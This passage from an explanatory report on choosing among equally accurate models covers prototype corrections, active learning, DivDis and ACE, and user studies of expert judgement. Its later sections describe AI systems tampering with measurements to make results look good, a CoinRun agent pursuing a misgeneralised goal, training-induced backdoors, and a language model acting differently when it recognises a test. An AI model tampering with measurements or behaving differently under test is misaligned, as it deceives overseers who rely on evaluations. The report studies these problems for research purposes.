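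After such a warning, a doctor can first ask for more prototypes. If the program still does not allow the removal, the analyst can cover the lesions, as Bissoto and colleagues did, and check whether the network still predicts the diagnosis. Images from another clinic would show whether the clue works elsewhere. If it turns out to be an artefact, the doctor should remove it and accept the lower score, because the clue had inflated the original accuracy. Removing it may require a wider tolerance for loss. Donnelly and colleagues used a limit of 10% above the lowest loss in most experiments but 20% for the bird images with squares, where they knew the training loss was misleading.

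### Retraining on corrected explanations

Methods that retrain the whole network can change which features it learns. In the method of Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, an expert marks the pixels that should not matter in a training image. The program then adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda \sum_n \sum_d \left( A_{nd} \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^2$$

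*A*ₙd is 1 if the expert marked pixel *d* of image *n* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The pixel's value is *x*ₙd, and the predicted probability of class *k* is *ŷ*ₙₖ. The derivative measures how much a small change to the pixel would change the predictions. The penalty therefore discourages the network from responding to marked pixels.

Ross and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, as high as on digits without squares.

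Analysts cannot use held-out accuracy to choose the penalty's strength, λ, if the held-out data contain the same misleading clue. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the penalty about as large as the rest of the loss.

Marking pixels takes a lot of work. In an artificial task with tiny coloured images, it took about 1,000 marked images to make the network switch from one rule to another, or 50 if every training step included some of them. Each mark also applies to only one image, so an expert who marks a sticker in one photograph has to mark it again in the next. When a network is very confident, small changes to a pixel may barely affect its prediction, so the penalty can be low even if the network relies on that pixel.

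In *explanatory interactive learning*, a program repeatedly shows a person some images and the regions that influenced the network's predictions, the person corrects the regions, and the program retrains the network. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski and Stammer, 2020) applied this approach to scientific data.

ProtoPDebug uses the same kind of loop but asks about prototypes instead of pixels. When a user rejects a prototype, the program cuts out the region that it responds to and adds it to a list of forbidden examples. It then retrains the network with an additional penalty:

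$$\frac{1}{v} \sum_{y} \max_{p \in P_y,\; f \in F_y} \text{act}(p, f)$$

Here *v* is the number of classes, *P*y contains the prototypes of class *y*, *F*y contains its forbidden examples, and act(*p*, *f*) measures how strongly prototype *p* responds to example *f*. The penalty is high if any prototype resembles a forbidden example, wherever it appears in an image. Users can also mark good prototypes, which the program tries to preserve.

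Bontempelli and colleagues compared ProtoPDebug with an earlier method that penalises prototypes for responding to marked pixels. They used five bird species and added coloured squares to the training photographs of three of them. With one correction for each of the three squares, ProtoPDebug matched a network trained on photographs without squares. The earlier method did not, even with marks on every training image.

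Real backgrounds were harder. After the user rejected the branches behind one species, the network began to use a chain instead. The user needed two rounds of corrections to make all the prototypes acceptable. The average F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect model, rose from 0.56 to 0.62.

They also trained a network to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and tested it on images from other collections. Corrections raised its F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54. The corrected network still made many mistakes, but this gain is better evidence of a real improvement than a gain on the original collection would be, because other collections are less likely to contain the same misleading marks.

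A user can therefore start with Proto-RSet, which takes seconds, and retrain the network if it can't make a requested removal or if the network does badly on images from other sources. Retraining takes longer and may introduce new faults, so the user has to inspect the prototypes again.

Research since 2025 has tried to make corrections more reliable. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) replaces the penalty on small changes with one that also accounts for larger changes to the marked pixels, and reports 20% fewer errors on test images than earlier methods. The method still depends on someone marking the right pixels. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) finds that models trained with reasons as well as labels agree with each other more often, so the reasons help determine which of the possible models training produces.

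Some prototypes mix good and bad evidence, such as a wing and the branch beside it, so removing the prototype would also remove the good evidence. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users split such a prototype in two. Users sort the image regions the prototype responds to into two groups, and the program creates a new prototype for each group.

All these methods depend on the quality of people's corrections. Elhadri and colleagues warn that feedback can reduce accuracy when useful features do not match human intuition. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested whether people correct a model less well when many of its mistakes appear early or late. In two experiments with a total of 713 participants, people saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where a model had found a face, and moved the box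 if it was in the wrong place. Their corrections were generally good, and the order of the mistakes had small and inconsistent effects on quality. But finding a face takes no special knowledge, so we can infer little about whether a doctor can tell which parts of a skin image are valid evidence.

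## Asking questions that separate the remaining hypotheses

In most of the methods described so far, the expert inspects the candidates and decides what to object to. A program can take over part of this work by finding questions on which the candidates disagree. Each answer then rules out some candidates, and the expert spends no time on points where they all agree.

### How many answers a choice takes

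A yes-or-no answer divides the candidates into two groups and rules out one. A series of *n* answers has 2ⁿ possible outcomes, so it can distinguish at most 2ⁿ candidates. The data scientist in the TimberTrek example began with 1,365 trees. Ten answers can distinguish only 1,024, so she would need at least 11 to be sure of reaching a single tree. After she excluded every tree that used age or sex, 33 were left. Five answers can distinguish only 32, so she would need at least six more to be sure.

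She can get close to these minimums only if each question splits the remaining trees about evenly. If a share *p* of the candidates implies "yes", and all candidates are equally likely to be right, the answer provides on average

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. One bit is enough to halve the number of candidates. For 1,365 trees:

| Split | Average information | Average number of trees left |
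|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1.00 bits | 683 |
| 25% / 75% | 0.81 bits | 853 |
| 10% / 90% | 0.47 bits | 1,119 |
| 1% / 99% | 0.08 bits | 1,338 |

A question that splits the remaining trees unevenly can still be worth asking if the expert has a strong view. Excluding age and sex left only 2.4% of the trees, fewer than five even splits would have left. A program that treats all trees as equally likely would have ranked that question low, so the analyst should first ask the expert for known requirements.

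Suppose 33 trees differ only in their age cut-off. Each question about someone in the middle of the remaining range halves the list, so six answers are enough. Sometimes, though, no question splits the list evenly. Suppose instead that one tree predicts "no" for everyone, and each of the other 32 makes an exception for a different small group. A question about someone in one of these groups separates only one tree from the rest. If the tree without exceptions is correct, the expert has to answer 32 questions.

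*When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) defines a measure of this difficulty, the *disagreement coefficient*. It is based on the candidates that differ from the correct one on at most a share *r* of cases. The coefficient is the largest value, for any *r* above a chosen minimum, of the share of cases on which at least two of these candidates disagree, divided by *r*. If neighbouring age cut-offs differ for 1% of people, the coefficient is 2. If each exception covers 1% of people and the tree without exceptions is correct, the coefficient is 32.

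### What wrong answers do

Suppose an expert gets 10% of answers wrong, and the program permanently removes every tree that conflicts with an answer. The correct tree then has a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) of surviving 11 questions and a 53% chance of surviving six.

A safer program keeps every candidate and adjusts its weight. After each answer, it multiplies the weights of the candidates that agree with it by 0.9 and those of the others by 0.1. If two candidates start with equal weights and three of four answers favour one of them, that candidate ends up with about 99% of the weight. But even a question that splits the weight in half now provides only 0.53 bits, so a reliable choice among 1,365 trees takes about 20 answers instead of 11.

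This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. An expert with a mistaken belief will make the same mistake each time the question comes up. Similarly, asthma would appear to lower the risk in the pneumonia records no matter how many cases the program looked up.

If the answer to a question establishes a requirement, a program can discard every tree that breaks it. But the program can't discard a tree for wrongly predicting one outcome, such as whether a person reoffended, because even the best trees for the COMPAS data get about 30% of cases wrong.

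### Committees of trees

*Active learning* refers to methods that choose which cases to label. In *query by committee*, several models vote on each unlabelled case, and the program selects the case with the most evenly split vote for labelling.

*Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* uses the Rashomon set as the committee. Its method, UNREAL, lists the good trees, groups those that make identical predictions and keeps one from each group. It queries the label of the case these trees disagree on most, adds the labeled case to the training data and lists the good trees again. As labels accumulate, the number of distinct trees generally falls, sometimes to one.

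UNREAL did better than a committee of 100 random-forest trees on all five data sets, with a gain of up to 20% on MONK-1, an artificial puzzle. Removing duplicate trees mattered less than expected, and a version that kept them sometimes did slightly better, perhaps because complex trees have more duplicates and so get more votes. The abstract also claims faster convergence in theory, but the paper leaves the proof to future work.

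The method is slow for a live interview. On a sample of 200 people from the COMPAS data, a run took 8.5 hours on average, or about four minutes per question with 128 cases to ask about.

The successor to UNREAL comes from Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *REALitrees*. It uses SORTD, the faster listing program, and gives each tree *h* a vote proportional to

$$e^{-\beta L(h)},$$

where *L(h)* is the tree's loss. With β = 100, a tree whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's gets 37% as much weight. On 20 data sets, this method often reached 70% of the possible gain in accuracy with fewer than half the labels that random selection needed. Random-forest committees were less predictable and sometimes needed more than twice as many labels as random selection.

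When Nguyen and colleagues made the task harder by flipping 25% of the labels, their method levelled off nearly 100 questions earlier than the random forests, but with 45% flipped it had no advantage. In another test, the true rule was a weighted sum of 20 inputs, which short trees represent badly, and every tree committee did worse than random selection. A committee picks the cases on which its members disagree, and these need not be the cases they all get wrong.

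The problem can be worse when a program measures the uncertainty of a single model. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, use the example of a classifier for land birds and water birds. In most training photographs the background matches the bird, so the classifier learns to recognise the background. It is then confidently wrong about a water bird on land, and a program that requests labels only for uncertain cases never requests one for that photograph. They instead average the uncertainty over all photographs from each source, such as a camera or a region, and request labels from the sources with the highest averages. This improved accuracy on the group of photographs where the classifier did worst.

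### Training networks to disagree

A committee of networks has the same weakness if all its members have learned the background. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, therefore train networks to find different rules before asking anyone to choose among them. In their example, every training photograph shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand, so a classifier can fit the photographs perfectly by recognising either the animal or the background. Their method, DivDis, also needs unlabelled photographs from the new setting, where some cows stand on sand.

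The network has a shared backbone and two or more *heads*, small final layers that each make their own prediction. Training minimises

$$\sum_i L_{\text{label}}(f_i) + \lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j} L_{\text{MI}}(f_i,f_j) + \lambda_2\sum_i L_{\text{share}}(f_i),$$

where *f*ᵢ is head *i* and the two λ values set the weights of the second and third terms:

- *L*label is the usual prediction loss on the labelled photographs, so every head has to fit the training data.
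- *L*MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled photographs. It measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's.
- *L*share penalises a head whose overall share of "cow" predictions on the new photographs is far from an expected value. Without it, a head could differ from the others by calling every new photograph a cow.

Penalising mutual information is different from rewarding disagreement. A head that always gives the opposite answer on new photographs may be using the same clue in reverse. The table shows the mutual information for four invented pairs of heads, each of which predicts "cow" half the time:

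| Pair of heads | Share of new photographs on which they agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 100% | 1 bit |
| Opposite | 0% | 1 bit |
| Unrelated | 50% | 0 bits |
| Mostly alike | 90% | 0.53 bits |

After training, the program ranks the new photographs by how much the heads' predictions differ. A person labels the few with the largest differences, and the program keeps the head that gets the most of them right. If one head has learned to recognize the animal and another the background, a single labeled photograph of a cow on sand can be enough to choose between them.

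Labelling a random sample also works but takes more answers. Lee and colleagues prove that the best of *N* heads wins with a probability of at least 1 − δ after

$$m=\frac{2(\ln 2N-\ln\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the two best heads. With two heads, a gap of 30 percentage points and a 95% chance of success, this comes to 98 labels. It is a worst-case guarantee, and in one of their tests 32 random labels were enough, while one label was enough when the program picked the most disputed case. They suggest a third option that needs no new labels, which is to show a person the image regions each head relies on.

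### What DivDis achieved in 2022

The clearest test used bird photographs in which the background always matched the bird during training. The table gives accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, where guessing would get 50%:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% |
| Choosing between two ordinary networks | 36.0% |
| Group DRO, which trains for the worst group | 47.1% |
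| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing between two ordinary networks helped little because both had learned to rely on the background. Most of the gain from DivDis therefore came from producing a suitable candidate. Group DRO needs some exceptions in the training data, and it had no access to the unlabelled photographs with mixed backgrounds. The comparison therefore shows the value of those photographs as much as the value of DivDis.

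DivDis also reached 90.4% accuracy on a large set of tumour images from a hospital outside the training data, against 86.7% for the best rival that used unlabelled images. The gain was smaller on chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, many of whom already had a drain in place. Among images without a drain, the AUC rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737. On a common test with photographs of celebrities, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%, while a rival reached 81.1% when tuned on labelled groups and 40.6% without such labels.

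### Why the right hypothesis may not be among the candidates

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) examined DivDis and D-BAT in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. D-BAT, a similar method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), rewards networks for disagreeing as much as possible. To test only the candidate networks, they assumed that someone would always pick the best one.

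Both methods depended heavily on the unlabelled data. DivDis worked best when the misleading clue was right on half of the new images, and D-BAT when it was wrong on all of them. At other proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. The table of invented heads shows why. If the background matches the animal in 90% of the new photographs, an animal head and a background head agree on 90% of them. Their mutual information is then 0.53 bits, so DivDis penalises the pair it is meant to find.

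The choice of network also affected accuracy. Replacing the best network with the second best lowered it by 10 to 20 percentage points, and no network was best on both data sets. In an experiment with D-BAT, a simple network got 89.2% of the test images right and a more complex one, ResNet18, got 56.7%. With different unlabelled images and the same training data, the simple network got 55.4% right and ResNet18 got 77.0%.

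Adding more candidates did not solve the problem. On the bird photographs, DivDis using the second-best network had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. Benoit and colleagues also prove that diversity alone does not guarantee a good hypothesis. For 100 new images with two possible labels, there can be 199 hypotheses that all fit the training data, with any two agreeing on at most half the new images, and none doing better than guessing.

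There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to give each of 100 images one of two labels, and a flexible network could in principle produce any of them. Telling them all apart takes 100 answers, which means labelling every image. So a few questions are enough only if something else, such as the network's design or earlier training, has already ruled out nearly all the possibilities.

### Methods since 2023

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, try to remove the dependence on a particular mix of images. The user sets the smallest share of new images on which the two heads should disagree. The program finds the images on which they already disagree most, up to that share, and trains them to disagree more confidently on those images. The heads can still agree on the rest.

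This works if the stated share is about right. Across six data sets, a setting of 10% gave the best results when the rules really differed on 10% of images. A setting of 50% was best when they differed on half or more, but did poorly when they differed on fewer. On the standard bird photographs, where training includes some exceptions, the results for the worst group were:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
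|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1% ± 10.2 |
| ACE, set to 10% | 53.9% ± 12.8 |
| DivDis | 67.7% ± 8.1 |
| ACE, set to 50% | 70.9% ± 2.3 |

Daniels and colleagues choose the setting without labels by training with several values and taking the highest one that doesn't greatly increase the loss on held-out data. They describe their threshold for too large an increase as somewhat ad hoc. They also warn that heads can learn to disagree over irrelevant features.

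*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) shows how to train diverse networks without a separate set of unlabelled images. But some variation is still needed. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that if a misleading clue behaves the same way in every setting, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the right rule. A few very different settings can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

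### Reaching the coin or going right

The same ambiguity can affect the goal a program learns. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. CoinRun is a video game used to test such agents. The character starts at the left of each level and has to avoid monsters and lava. The only reward is for collecting a coin.

In the standard levels the coin is always at the far right, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) moved the coin to random places after training. The agent could still handle the obstacles, but it tended to miss the coin and run to the end of the level. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training.

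More varied training can prevent the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. But the designer has to realise beforehand that the coin's position matters.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, instead applied an early version of ACE after the original training. Their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and received no reward there. The program compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. An overseer then needs to answer only one question, by looking at an image that each candidate scores highly and picking the one that shows success. The agent trained further with the chosen reward function. The results on 50,000 new levels were:

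| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Trained on the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| Trained on the chosen candidate | 71.7% |

The standard agent mostly picked up coins that happened to be on its way. The agent with the chosen reward function sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, which is good evidence that its goal had changed. It still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The study has no agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so it doesn't show whether these misses came from a flawed reward function or a lack of skill. The agent with the chosen reward function also had some extra practice in the new levels, which may explain part of its gain.

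Armstrong and colleagues say this solves the CoinRun challenge and suggest that the method could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation. One game with two easily pictured goals is weak evidence that it could scale that far. A single answer from the overseer was enough because the program had already narrowed the possible goals to two, one of which was right.

### Steering what a language model learns

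Training examples for a language model can also fit several rules. Suppose a developer wants a model to introduce itself to users, but the example replies also flatter them. The model may learn both habits, and nothing in the examples shows that the developer wants only the introduction.

*Inoculation prompting* deals with this by adding to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted habit. In the example, the instruction would ask the model to flatter. As *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes it, the developer puts the instruction before the first user message during training and leaves it out when people use the model. A plausible explanation is that the model can then learn "flatter when told to" instead of "always flatter". *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that adding a single instruction effectively reduced unwanted side effects of training.

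The added instruction may leave a *backdoor*, a cue that brings the unwanted habit back, and may weaken habits the developer wanted to keep. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) addresses both problems by adding the instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted habit and giving clean examples neutral, unrelated or opposite instructions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes an alternative to the prompts and tests it on mixtures such as citing academic sources while giving dangerous medical advice. It reports more selective learning and fewer surprising backdoors.

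In concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced in 2025, researchers look for directions in the network's internal activity that correspond to an unwanted concept. They block those directions during training, so the model has to learn the task without them.

All these methods require the developer to identify the unwanted rule before or during training, so they don't help with a rule that nobody has thought of. They are closer to training under a constraint than to choosing among candidates.

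Daniels and colleagues tested ACE, an approach closer to DivDis, on two small language models. The task was to detect *measurement tampering*, where an AI system makes its results look good by interfering with the measurements. In the labelled examples the measurements are always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" fit equally well. Some unlabelled examples involve tampering, and on those the two rules give different answers. ACE trained one head for each rule. On one data set it came within one percentage point of the best method's AUC. On the other it beat most other methods but not the best, which looks for signs of tampering in the individual measurements.

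### Where the comparison with short trees breaks down

Although a program can list all the short trees, nobody can list all the rules a large network might have learned. So if an expert rejects both heads or both reward functions, this shows only that the program should look for more.

A program that picks the best candidate will pick one even when all of them are wrong, but the labels can help reveal this. With two heads and two possible labels, exactly one head is right about each disputed case. If one has learned the true rule, it should get nearly all of 16 disputed cases right. A score of 10 to 6 suggests that neither has, or that many of the labels are wrong. Disputed cases can't reveal mistakes that both heads make, so the person should also label some cases on which the heads agree.

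In one of Lee and colleagues' own tests, a candidate was missing. Each image combined four small pictures, and any of the four was enough to predict the label in training. With four heads, the best head for the hardest picture was only 53.4% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing and 68.7% for a network trained specifically on that picture.

People also have to understand the question. Anyone can see whether a game character has reached a coin, but in a case of measurement tampering, a person who looks only at the measurements would call the outcome good and choose the wrong head. The cases that separate two rules can be the ones where the usual evidence is misleading.

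Finally, a model may behave differently in a test than in use. A short tree always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, and anyone can check which inputs it uses. A language model can respond to small cues in its instructions, as the work on backdoors shows. It might follow the rule "never flatter" or the rule "never flatter when this looks like a test". If it can recognise every test, both rules produce the same answer to every question the developer asks, so each question provides zero bits about which rule it follows. To separate the rules, the developer needs evidence from ordinary use, from tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use, or from inside the network.

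## Whether experts choose well, and how to test their choice

Every method described so far depends at some point on an expert's judgement. If the expert rejects a good model or accepts a bad one, the program will not correct the mistake.

A model can satisfy the user and meet the requirement without doing better in use, though these three outcomes are easy to confuse. In the invented hospital described earlier, removing the asthma effect may satisfy the doctor and meet the requirement that asthma must not lower the predicted risk, but it saves very few of the asthmatic patients.

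### Seven data scientists and one loan curve

Wang and colleagues tested GAM Changer, their program for editing curves by hand, with seven data scientists who already used additive models at work. Four worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in media. After an eight-minute tutorial, each participant edited a model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the tool's ease of use 6.14 on average, and all seven gave it a 7 for enjoyment. They volunteered through a notice on the website of a library for additive models, so they may have been more inclined to like the tool than most people.

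They agreed much less about what to edit. In one curve, the predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debts went from 0% to 3% of income, levelled off, and then fell between 8% and 40%. The model therefore treated people with almost no debt as riskier than people with a little. Five participants thought this made sense, because people without debts may have little experience with loans. They still disagreed about what to do:

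- One raised the low end to make the curve monotone, arguing that other inputs, such as the number of open accounts, would account for inexperience.
- Another made the same edit because a lender should not punish people for having no debt.
- A third kept the pattern and smoothed out small bumps that looked like overfitting.
- A fourth was uncomfortable with raising the low end and would have asked finance experts first.
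- The fifth objected to editing by hand in general, and thought it more "objective" to retrain the model until it learned the expected patterns.

The researchers suggested raising the low end as one of the tasks, so the two people who did it may partly have been following instructions. Their reasons also need different kinds of checking. An analyst can test whether other inputs account for inexperience. Editing one curve by hand leaves the others unchanged, so those inputs account for inexperience only as much as they did before the edit. Data cannot settle whether a lender should penalise people for having no debt.

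The study had no correct answer to compare the edits with, and it did not measure how the edited models performed in use. One participant said that in their own work, making curves monotone and removing small bumps had improved accuracy after deployment, but the paper gives no figures for this.

### What practitioners miss in model explanations

Controlled studies can measure judgement better, because the researchers know what is wrong with the model. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, built six common problems into an exercise with census data on income. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored a model using charts. Some saw the curves of an additive model, and the others saw charts from SHAP, a program that divides the credit for a complex model's prediction among its inputs.

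On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of suspicion. Ten of the 11 doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would still work, but only one noticed that three job categories were the same employer under different names. The researchers had also replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. This produced a spike in predicted income at 38, which only four people questioned. One of the others remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

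The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw scrambled explanations, in which the least important inputs appeared as the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it significantly less ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two-thirds gave ratings above neutral. People understood the charts of the readable additive model better than SHAP's, and when the charts were scrambled they were more sceptical of the additive model. Those who read the charts more accurately also gave lower deployment ratings.

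Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, tested whether such tools improve understanding at all. They randomly assigned 119 practitioners to five groups and asked each person five multiple-choice questions about a model and its data:

| Tool | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 19.7 min |
| Charts of an additive model | 44.2% | 3.9 min |
| SHAP charts | 42.4% | 4.6 min |
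| Microsoft's interactive dashboard | 40.9% | 3.3 min |
| Google's interactive What-If Tool | 41.7% | 4.6 min |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so guessing would have scored 40%. The people with tools scored barely higher, partly because the researchers had designed some wrong answers to be tempting. For example, one option matched the most obvious feature of a chart, and another matched a common belief about who earns more. Kaur and colleagues attribute the result to *satisficing*, or settling for the first answer that seems good enough.

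The group without a tool could make similar charts by writing code, and the optional hints supplied some of them, so the experiment does not show that charts are useless. These participants had to work harder for their answers, which may be why they understood more. Everyone received the same $25 gift card, so participants had little reason to take their time. An expert responsible for a real model might be more careful. The researchers had hoped that interactive tools would encourage careful thought, but people found them more tiring than static charts and did no better with them.

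### Experts favour explanations that match their beliefs

Doctors know far more about medicine than these participants knew about census data, but that knowledge can mislead them in a different way. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 doctors and 22 computer-science students whether they would recommend various image classifiers, all supposedly 97% accurate. For each classifier, they saw which parts of an image had supposedly influenced the prediction, and a score from 0 to 1 for how closely this explanation matched the model's actual behaviour. A score of 0.05 means the highlighted parts reveal almost nothing about how the model works.

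On chest X-rays, doctors recommended the models whose explanations highlighted the medically relevant area, even when the score was very low. Students tended to rely on the score, although not all the results for them were statistically significant. The researchers then gave the students, but not the doctors, a short lesson on telling male from female monarch butterflies. When judging models for that task, the students relied on what they had learned, while the doctors relied on the score. The bias toward explanations that match what one knows therefore seems to come from knowing the subject, even if only from a short lesson.

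The study was small, and the researchers had invented the models and drawn the explanations by hand. The danger is also smaller with a short tree than with the pictures in a prototype network, because the tree's explanation is the model itself.

More explanations do not necessarily correct a mistaken first impression. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) found that people using a dashboard with several explanations often fixed on the one they found most intuitive. They took any others that seemed to agree with it as confirmation and disregarded the rest. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that people trusted a model more when they liked its outcomes, whether or not it was fair. But people who understood a biased model better were more likely to notice the bias, which lowered their trust.

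An expert who picks the tree that looks right is partly selecting for agreement with their own beliefs. This is the purpose of expert choice when those beliefs are correct, but wrong beliefs can't be detected by comparing accuracy, because all the candidates are about equally accurate.

### Satisfaction can rise as judgement gets worse

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts who will pass the American bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass. It is 93.7% accurate, but predicting that everyone will pass would be 94.8% accurate.

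They showed 83 people the model's predictions for eight candidates. One group saw each candidate's profile and the prediction, a second also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw further charts and profiles of similar candidates. The added information was correct but didn't help show whether the model was fair. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They were also more satisfied with the explanation, and when they misjudged a candidate, they were more often following the model. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either other group. No participant worked out the full rule.

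Written as a decision tree, this model would have two questions, and most people would immediately see what was wrong with it. The study is therefore a warning more about dashboards that surround a model with detail than about showing people the model itself.

Other evidence suggests that satisfaction is a poor guide. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which, when the predictions were wrong, people did best with the explanations they liked and trusted least. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people used explanations to work out which goal an agent was pursuing, much as the overseer in the CoinRun experiment had to recognise success. Neither their confidence nor how easy they found the task predicted whether they were right. In the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues, however, people who were more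 confident that they understood the charts read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49).

Experience with AI helps only a little. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people with such experience switched to a wrong AI suggestion in 32.3% of cases, compared with 40.2% for people without it. But the experienced group also accepted correct suggestions slightly less often when their own answer was wrong (47.1% against 51.0%), so part of the difference is general caution.

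Showing people a model's weaknesses may help more. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the AI answers people accepted were least often wrong when the explanation gave points both for and against the answer. An analyst with a shortlist of trees could similarly show, next to each tree, the cases it gets wrong.

In most of these studies, people judged one model at a time. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) comes closer to testing a real choice by asking people to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers from their explanations. However, the researchers had selected images on which the more accurate models had more reasonable explanations. Models in a Rashomon set are about equally accurate, so a more reasonable explanation doesn't indicate higher accuracy on similar data.

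The table shows what the main user studies measured. None of them measured how a chosen model performed in use.

| Study | Satisfaction or trust | Correct judgement, or requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Ratings of the tool | – |
| Kaur and colleagues, 2020 | Confidence, readiness for deployment | Problems noticed, charts read correctly |
| Kaur and colleagues, 2024 | Confidence, ease of use | Questions answered correctly |
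| Han and colleagues | Willingness to recommend a model | – |
| Correll and colleagues | Satisfaction, trust | Candidates judged correctly, bias noticed |
| VAR evaluation | Experts' comments | – |
| Proto-RSet study | – | Coloured squares removed, accuracy without them |

### The best scorer looks better than it is

Test scores can mislead even an expert with perfect judgement. Suppose 33 trees are all truly 72% accurate, and an analyst tests them on 1,000 cases. Each score has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so some trees will score above 72% by luck. If the trees' errors are independent, the highest score will be about 75% on average.

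The expected size of this bias is

$$c_N \, \sigma \sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where σ is the standard error, ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two candidates, and *c*ₙ is the average of the largest of *N* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 33 candidates it is 2.08.

Trees from the same Rashomon set usually make many of the same mistakes, so their scores rise and fall together and the bias is smaller. If any two equally accurate trees disagree on a share *d* of *n* test cases, then σ√(1 − ρ) equals √(*d*/2*n*). The table gives the bias in percentage points for 1,000 test cases:

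| Candidates | Independent scores | Any two disagree on 10% of cases | Any two disagree on 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 33 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

The bias is smaller if the candidates really differ in accuracy, because the winner is then more likely to be one of the better ones. It is larger for measures based on few people. With a group of 100, the standard error is about 4.5 points, and the best-scoring of 33 independent candidates would look about 9 points better on that group than it really is.

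The remedy is a final test set that nobody uses until the team has chosen a tree. With 5,000 cases, the team might use 3,000 to list the trees, 1,000 to choose among them and 1,000 for the final test. The final score still has a standard error of 1.4 points, but luck in the selection no longer inflates it. If the team dislikes the result and picks another tree, it needs new test cases.

An expert can also avoid the bias by reading the trees without seeing their scores. Choosing a tree because its questions make medical sense does not favour trees that scored well by chance.

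A small data set may not have enough cases to split into three parts. Zhang, Tran and Weng (2025), in *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework*, cite research showing that ordinary cross-validation often gives optimistic estimates after a model has been selected. Nested cross-validation repeats the whole selection within each part of the data and tests the result on cases left out of that selection. This reduces the bias, but it takes a lot of computing and is unstable with few cases.

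### Stress tests and perturbation tests

A final test set from the same source cannot show how a model will perform under different conditions. The analyst should therefore test the shortlisted models on harder data before choosing one.

A stress test uses cases designed to expose a particular weakness. In one such test, D'Amour and colleagues found in 2020 that image classifiers with almost equal standard scores differed widely on pixelated images. The expert can often suggest what to test. If a hospital model might rely on the time of day, for example, the analyst can shift every timestamp by a few hours and count how many predictions change. It is best to write these tests before anyone has a favourite model, because people may otherwise design tests that their favourite will pass.

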